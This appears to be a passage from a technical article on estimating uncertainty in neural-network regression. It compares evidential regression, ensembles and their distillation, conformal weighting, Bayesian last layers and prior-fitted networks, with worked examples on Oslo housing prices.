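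Nobody has properly explained the difference. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images need a better model of density. Another possible reason is that the synthetic data is built so that unusual inputs are also the ones with large errors, whereas a photograph of Tyrol can look unusual in ways that don't affect the count of building pixels. The hidden units may also lack the information the check needs, since a network can discard differences between inputs that don't affect its predicted mean. Some methods constrain the network during training to preserve distances between inputs. Gustafsson and colleagues tried one such constraint, spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink its input, and saw no significant improvement.

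The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg is more optimistic, rating several density and distance methods as top-tier at recognising unfamiliar inputs. These methods need far less computation than an ensemble because they use only one network. They include DDU, which uses the density of hidden units, and DUE, which puts a Gaussian process on top of the network. But the ratings come mostly from classification, often from tests where the unfamiliar inputs belong to a completely different data set. Telling photographs of animals from photographs of house numbers is much easier than telling Australian skin lesions from Austrian ones.

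### Variances that grow with distance

Instead of refusing to predict, a model can use distance to widen its intervals. Detlefsen and colleagues do this by changing the formula for the variance:

σ²(x) = (1 − ν) · σ²_network(x) + ν · η

Here η is a large variance that the user chooses in advance, and ν rises from about 0 to 1 with the distance from x to the nearest of a set of reference points, which training places among the data. If the network's variance for a flat is 0.35, η is 4 and the flat is far enough away that ν = 0.5, the predicted variance is about 2.2. Of the six methods compared on the paper's toy curve, including a deep ensemble and a Gaussian process, only this one followed the noise within the data without underestimating it and became uncertain outside the data.

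The drawback is that the uncertainty far from the data equals η, an assumed value. The formula also requires a meaningful distance between inputs, which exists for floor area and coordinates but hardly for the pixels of a photograph.

*Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) gets a similar effect by training on artificial inputs outside the data, where it pulls the variance towards a prior. On the same toy curve, a prior on the variance without these extra inputs did not produce reliable uncertainty outside the data, presumably because an ordinary prior enters the loss only at the training points.

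### Weighting the held-out data

Weighted conformal prediction also accounts for how familiar an input is. It trains a classifier to tell the training inputs from the new ones and uses the result to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. These estimates weight the held-out points that set the width of the intervals, so points that resemble the new inputs count for more. The new input also gets a weight, and if that weight is too large, no finite interval reaches the target coverage and the method gives no useful answer.

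In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, this worked well under moderate shift. Coverage was 95% on average and 91% in the worst subgroup, compared with 91% and 83% for the same method without weights. But on the small data sets it often gave no interval, for example on 76% of the yacht data, because a few held-out points had most of the weight. Under severe shift it gave no interval for 98% of points in the five data sets where the test inputs lie outside the training range. That is appropriate, though it leaves the user without a prediction. On the concrete data it gave intervals for 3% of points, and these contained only 67% of the targets.

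All these checks use only the inputs, so they can miss a change in how the target depends on those inputs. Lawal and colleagues give a real example from an air-quality sensor on an Italian road, with a model trained on data from before December. At most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range on any one input, so the inputs looked similar to the training data. But cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded to carbon monoxide, and the deep ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 77% to 84% of the true values in each month from December to March. A crash in the Oslo housing market would cause the same problem, because prices would fall while the flats stayed the same. Detecting such a change requires regularly comparing predictions with new sale prices.

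## Can a single network report what it does not know?

Ensembles need several networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and the familiarity checks add a separate score. Training one network to output its epistemic uncertainty directly takes less computation. The best-known method of this kind, deep evidential regression, has a basic flaw because its likelihood stays the same however the network divides the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Other methods can determine the division, but each needs information that an ordinary data set doesn't contain.

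### Four numbers per input

A mean-variance network outputs one mean and one variance. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, treat both as unknown and train the network to output a distribution over them. This distribution, the normal-inverse-gamma, has four parameters: γ, ν, α and β. To draw from it, one first draws a variance σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, then a mean μ from a Gaussian centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. The outputs have these readings:

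prediction = γ

aleatoric variance = average of σ² = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = variance of μ = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is therefore the aleatoric variance divided by ν. This suggests reading ν as a number of imaginary observations. With ν = 100, we know the mean about as precisely as we would after 100 sales of identical flats.

Averaging the Gaussian over all values of μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for the target, with centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να). Training minimises minus the logarithm of its density at the observed value, plus a regulariser:

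λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

Amini and colleagues call the last factor the total evidence. The regulariser penalises a large error more heavily when the total evidence is high, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. They report that λ = 0 gives overconfident estimates and that a high λ inflates the uncertainty.

"Deep Evidential Regression" compares its method with the published results for deep ensembles of five networks on nine small public data sets. The evidential network had a lower NLL on protein structure (2.63 against 2.83) and was practically tied on the energy use of buildings (1.39 against 1.38). It took about 0.9 milliseconds per prediction, against 3.4 for the ensemble. But these NLL scores depend only on the Student-t distribution, so they measure the total uncertainty, not how it is divided between noise in the data and the network's lack of knowledge. Student-t outputs also had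 good likelihoods in the earlier comparisons, where they were not interpreted as evidence.

### Different splits, same loss

A Student-t distribution has three parameters and the network outputs four numbers, so different outputs can give the same distribution. The table shows this for α = 3 and an observed value 1 away from γ.

| ν | β | Student-t loss | Regulariser, before λ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
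|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.52 | 11 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.52 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.52 | 3.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

All three rows describe the same Student-t distribution, with 6 degrees of freedom, a squared scale of 4/3 and a total variance of 2. Their losses are equal for every possible observed value, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

The regulariser breaks the tie by favouring values of ν close to zero, which labels nearly all of the variance epistemic. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that this holds whatever the data are. They also explain that a single error is one number, so splitting it into a part from noise and a part from ignorance requires prior knowledge about at least one of them.

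In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues prove that every predictive distribution such a network can output corresponds to several settings of the four numbers. In a related classification problem, they trained 40 networks on the same data from different random starts. Without regularisation, the parameters that set the epistemic uncertainty differed widely between runs. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) still lists the ambiguity as an inherent issue with the method.

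### Why it seems to work

Evidential networks nevertheless tend to give high epistemic uncertainty where training data are missing. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues used the cubic from the deep-ensembles paper, y = x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. They trained 50 networks with different initial weights on 1,000 points with inputs between −4 and 4.

The regulariser lowers ν in proportion to the current error. Errors stay large for longer at inputs that the network fits late, so ν falls further there. Once the fit is good, ν nearly stops changing. The final ν therefore depends mostly on how fast the network learned the function at each input, and errors in the first passes through the data matter most. Training usually stops long before ν reaches its limit of zero, where it would be useless.

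The resulting estimates were wrong even on familiar inputs. The estimated aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, but the true value was 3. The scale of the whole Student-t distribution was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues propose using that scale as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as a rough indicator of epistemic uncertainty.

They then repeated an experiment by Amini and colleagues, in which a network predicts the depth of each pixel in indoor photographs. The original epistemic score was almost the same as the scale of the Student-t distribution, and the proposed indicator 1/√ν was less useful. They also trained an ordinary mean-variance network. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 updates, but by 45,000 it had become less well calibrated and better at separating indoor scenes from unfamiliar outdoor ones. They conclude that a Gaussian log-likelihood fit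 largely explains how evidential regression behaves.

*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports a further training problem, in which the gradient shrinks to zero for samples with very high predicted uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them. The paper adds another regulariser to counter this.

### A loss that rewards false certainty

Evidential regression averages the density over μ and σ² and then takes the logarithm. Another design, common in classification, computes the loss for each possible distribution and then averages the losses. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the second design leads to false certainty.

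The simplest case is a coin. Suppose 7 of 10 tosses came up heads, and a model must output a distribution over the coin's probability of heads. Putting all the probability on 70% gives an average loss of 0.61 per toss. Splitting it equally between 50% and 90% has the same mean but gives an average loss of 0.73, because the log loss is convex. The model therefore minimizes its loss by being completely certain of 70%, and the same would be true after 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads.

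Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to missing data. A proper scoring rule can teach a network the true distribution of outcomes because the outcomes in the training data are drawn from it. To learn a distribution over probabilities the same way, the network would need draws of the probability itself. A coin has only one probability of heads, so there are no such draws. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior.

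A penalty for moving away from a prior can therefore help, but its weight matters. If the penalty counts once for the whole data set, the best output is the Bayesian posterior. Evidential methods usually apply it at every training point with some strength λ. For the coin, with a uniform prior and λ = 0.01, the best output is then the posterior after 1/λ = 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, however many tosses there really were. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this failure for a wide class of evidential methods, whose epistemic uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data.

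Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget, a total amount of epistemic uncertainty for the training points that depends on λ. They tested whether the epistemic uncertainty from evidential networks matches the real uncertainty from limited data. For reference, they redrew the training set 100 times, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured the spread of the 100 predictions. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this spread, both where there were training data and where there were none. The difference changed little for values of λ up to 0.5.

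### The case for using the scores anyway

Many tasks only require ranking predictions by uncertainty, such as choosing which valuations a surveyor should check. Meinert and colleagues defend evidential regression for such tasks, as a heuristic whose numbers have no absolute meaning. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains its strong results at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and suggest that its scores may estimate how common an input's features are in the training data. Shen and colleagues also interpret evidential methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which work well despite their poor uncertainty estimates.

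*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, acknowledges that its loss doesn't lead to the right shape of distribution. It uses early stopping and a penalty on concentrated distributions to get a useful proxy for uncertainty.

The defence is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on the application. The loss does not guarantee a good ranking, so users have to check the ranking on held-out data that include unfamiliar inputs.

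### Sixteen molecular data sets

In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained evidential networks on 16 sets of molecules, with targets such as solubility, toxicity and binding to a protein. They used λ = 0.01 throughout.

The 90% intervals contained between 41% and 91% of the targets. Coverage was below 60% on seven data sets. It was near 90% on only two, where the network's typical error was 97% and 86% of the target's standard deviation, so its predictions were little better than always predicting the average. Coverage also depended heavily on λ. On CDK2, a set of molecules that inhibit an enzyme, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased coverage from 53% to 81%. A user could tune λ on held-out data, but scaling the intervals by a single factor would achieve the same result without retraining.

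The ranking was also unreliable. Gruich and colleagues tested whether the epistemic score was higher for molecules built on unfamiliar frameworks than for familiar ones. A random score would rank a pair of one unfamiliar and one familiar molecule correctly 50% of the time. The evidential score was correct 60% of the time on CDK2 but only 45% on BACE, another set of enzyme inhibitors, slightly worse than guessing. Using the disagreement between predictions made with randomly switched-off hidden units as the score gave 68% on BACE and 55% on CDK2. Two data sets are too few to rank the methods, but users of the heuristic should worry about the BACE result.

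They compare the evidential network with what they call a deep ensemble, which consists of five networks trained on squared error. The ensemble's 90% intervals contained 34% to 84% of the targets on eight data sets, but this is not evidence against ensembles trained on log-likelihood. The ensemble predicted more accurately than the evidential network on five of the eight. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes ensembles as a strong practical baseline, though they need a lot of computation to screen large numbers of molecules.

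The main aim of Gruich and colleagues was to use the split to improve predictions. They correct each prediction with the measured values of similar training molecules. In the simplest version, an identical neighbour moves the prediction by this share of the gap between them:

epistemic variance / (epistemic variance + aleatoric variance)

An arbitrary split causes a problem here. The settings ν = 1 and ν = 4 in the table above fit the data equally well, but the share is 50% for the first and 20% for the second.

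The best version uses a second network, trained to predict how much two molecules differ in the target, to pick 50 neighbours. It lowered the error on 14 of the 16 data sets, with a median reduction of 19.4%. But a plain average of the same neighbours' values, which ignores the split, was more accurate on 11 of the 16. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing good neighbours.

### Distilling an ensemble

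An ensemble can supply the draws that Bengs and colleagues found missing. For each input, every member of a deep ensemble outputs its own mean and variance, and these pairs are examples of what the distribution over means and variances should produce. Distillation trains a single network, the student, to reproduce them:

1. Train a deep ensemble in the usual way.
2. Run a large set of inputs through it and store each member's mean and variance. These inputs don't need observed targets.
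3. Train the student to output γ, ν, α and β for each input, minimising minus the logarithm of the normal-inverse-gamma density at the members' stored pairs.
4. Discard the ensemble and use the student for predictions.

The loss in step 3 determines the split. For example, if a member's mean is 1 away from γ and its variance is 1, the loss is 2.03 for ν = 1 and β = 2, and 2.63 for ν = 4 and β = 3.2. These two settings had equal losses with an observed price instead of the member's mean and variance.

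In the earlier example with five members, every member predicted a variance of 4, and the variance of their means was 0.02 on an ordinary input and 18 on a strange one. A student that matches these figures outputs ν = 4/0.02 = 200 for the ordinary input and 4/18 = 0.22 for the strange one. A student trained only to match the averaged distribution would learn total variances of 4.02 and 22, which are fine for prediction intervals but don't separate the predicted noise from the disagreement between members.

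Distillation reduces the computation needed for predictions, but training takes more computation than for the ensemble alone. The student also learns only from the inputs in step 2. If these are all flats from the training set, on which the members nearly agree, the student gets hardly any examples of high disagreement, and its ν for Sentrum is again an extrapolation. Adding flats from Sentrum helps, and their sale prices are not needed. The student is at best as good as its teacher, so any error that all members share remains undetected.

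### A Bayesian last layer

Bayesian methods replace the trained weights with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, which combines a prior with the data. A prediction is an average over this distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the exact average is out of reach for all but the simplest networks. Treating only the last layer this way is much easier, because the predicted mean is a weighted sum of the last hidden units z. With known Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the weights, the calculation is exact:

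1. Train the network as usual and freeze all layers except the last.
2. Run the training inputs through it and store z for each.
3. Compute the posterior covariance of the last layer's weights, Σ = (I/τ² + sum of z·zᵀ/σ²)⁻¹. Here τ² is the prior variance of each weight, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix.
4. For a new input, predict a total variance of σ² + zᵀΣz. The second term is the epistemic part.

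Suppose a network that predicts home prices in millions of kroner has two hidden units. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 for a detached house and 0 for a flat. The training data are 100 flats, the noise variance is 0.25 and each weight has a prior variance of 4. The weight on the first unit has a posterior variance of 1/(100/0.25 + 1/4), or about 0.0025. The weight on the second unit keeps its prior variance of 4, because that unit is 0 for every flat. Adding the noise variance gives a total predictive variance of 0.2525 for a flat and 4.2525 for a house, so the standard deviation rises from 0.50 to 2.06 million kroner.

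The extra uncertainty for houses comes entirely from the assumed prior, and it appears only if some hidden unit responds to detached houses. Training only on flats does nothing to preserve such a unit, and without one the network gives a house the same narrow interval as a flat. A Bayesian last layer also doesn't show which familiar inputs are noisy, which may be why the two that Jordahn and colleagues tested on large chemistry models did little better than a constant variance.

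When the exact calculation doesn't apply, there are several other versions. The Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss there, and can be applied to an already trained network. Variational last layers learn the Gaussian during training. SNGP puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of the network and constrains the earlier layers to preserve distances.

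Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, call the last-layer approach a different modelling choice from full Bayesian inference. For the whole network, people usually sample many sets of weights and average their predictions. The paper's method avoids the sampling by adding the model's own prediction to the training data as if it were a real observation, and measuring how much the fit changes. A larger change means that the training data constrained the prediction less. In the example above, adding a predicted flat sale would increase the curvature of the log posterior by a factor of 1.01, and adding a predicted house sale would increase it by a factor of 17. In their experiments, this method gave better calibrated predictions than the usual Laplace approximations.

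### Scoring several targets together

The settings ν = 1 and ν = 4 give the same distribution for one sale but different joint distributions for two sales of identical flats. Both sales share the unknown mean μ, so their prices are correlated, with a covariance equal to the epistemic variance. The correlation is 0.5 for ν = 1 and 0.2 for ν = 4. A joint prediction, which is one distribution over several targets, therefore contains information about the split between epistemic and aleatoric variance that separate predictions lack.

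This matters to a bank with loans on 100 identical flats in a district without sales. Suppose the variance of 2 is in squared millions of kroner. If half of it is epistemic, the average price of the 100 flats has a standard deviation of 1.00 million. If the epistemic variance is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.64 million. If the bank treated all the uncertainty as independent noise, it would get 0.14 million, because independent errors mostly cancel. A single mean-variance network gives the bank only this last figure.

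For joint predictions, the log-likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the joint density at all the observed values. Suppose the true correlation between flats is 0.5 and a model predicts 0.2. If the distributions are Gaussian, the expected extra loss is zero for one flat, 0.06 for two and 0.57 for ten, so a wrong split of the uncertainty is easier to detect in larger groups.

Training on groups of sales from one data set doesn't teach the network to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The network can learn the mean price of any flat it has seen sold, and the remaining errors are then independent. The groups have to come from places the network hasn't learned about. A bank could hold out each Oslo district in turn and score the joint prediction for all the sales there. About a dozen districts would be enough for a rough check on the model's epistemic uncertainty, but far too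 few to train it.

An ensemble gives joint predictions if the user picks one member at random and draws every target from it. A Bayesian last layer gives them because one set of weights applies to every input. The epinet, an extra network that Gillis and Trappenberg include among the last-layer methods, takes a random number as an additional input. Keeping that number fixed across several flats gives a joint sample with little more computation than a single network.

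### Training on many data sets

Prior-fitted networks, such as the TabPFN models, solve the shortage of unfamiliar places by inventing them in their synthetic training data. The network takes a whole data set as its input. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) calls the process behind each data set a task. One training step works like this:

1. Draw a task at random. It fixes how the target depends on the inputs and how large the noise is.
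2. Draw a small data set D from the task, plus one more input x with its target y.
3. Give the network D and x, and let it output a distribution q for the target.
4. Adjust the weights to lower −log q(y).

Ordinary log-likelihood training then produces a prediction that includes uncertainty about the task. To see why, collect all the training steps in which the network received the same D and the same x. Their targets don't all come from one task, because many tasks could have produced D. Each task contributes in proportion to its probability given D, so the targets follow the distribution

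p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, task) · p(task | D) d(task)

By Gibbs' inequality, the expected loss is lowest when q equals the Bayesian predictive distribution, so the network learns this distribution without computing a posterior. Its variance is the variance of the tasks' means plus the average of their noise variances. Bengs and colleagues objected that the true mean never varies in a single data set, but here it varies from task to task.

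Suppose each task is an invented city where all flats are identical. Average prices across cities have a mean of 5 million kroner and a standard deviation of 2 million, and individual sales scatter around their city's average with a standard deviation of 1 million. With no sales in D, the best prediction has mean 5 and variance 4 + 1 = 5. After one sale at 7 million, it has mean 6.6 and variance 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. After ten sales, the variance is about 1.1. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss outputs these values in a single pass.

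The result depends on the real data set resembling a draw from the synthetic tasks. If sales in a real city scatter with a standard deviation of 3 million, the network in this example still predicts a variance of about 1.1 after ten sales, and more sales bring it closer to 1, although the true variance is 9. Training on cities with many different noise levels solves this, because the network can then infer the level from D. But a district with no sales has no data to correct the assumptions, so the width of the interval depends on how much the synthetic districts differed from one another. The network must also be large enough, and trained long enough, to come close to the lowest loss. If the test inputs in training always resemble those in D, the network doesn't learn to extrapolate.

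The prediction includes both kinds of uncertainty but doesn't separate them. *Decoupled PFNs* proves that one predictive distribution can be split into signal and noise in a continuum of ways, the same ambiguity as in evidential regression. Its remedy is to train the network to predict the noiseless price and the noise separately, which is possible because the synthetic generator supplies both for every invented sale.

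In theory, the user of a standard prior-fitted network can also recover the split by building a joint prediction one sale at a time. In the example, the variance after one sale is 1.8. If the user adds a hypothetical second sale to D, each extra million in its price raises the predicted mean by 0.444 million, and 0.444 × 1.8 = 0.8, which is the epistemic variance. This works because the hypothetical sale changes the prediction only through what it reveals about the city. The method needs a few more passes through the network, and its accuracy depends on how consistent the network's predictions are across slightly different data sets.
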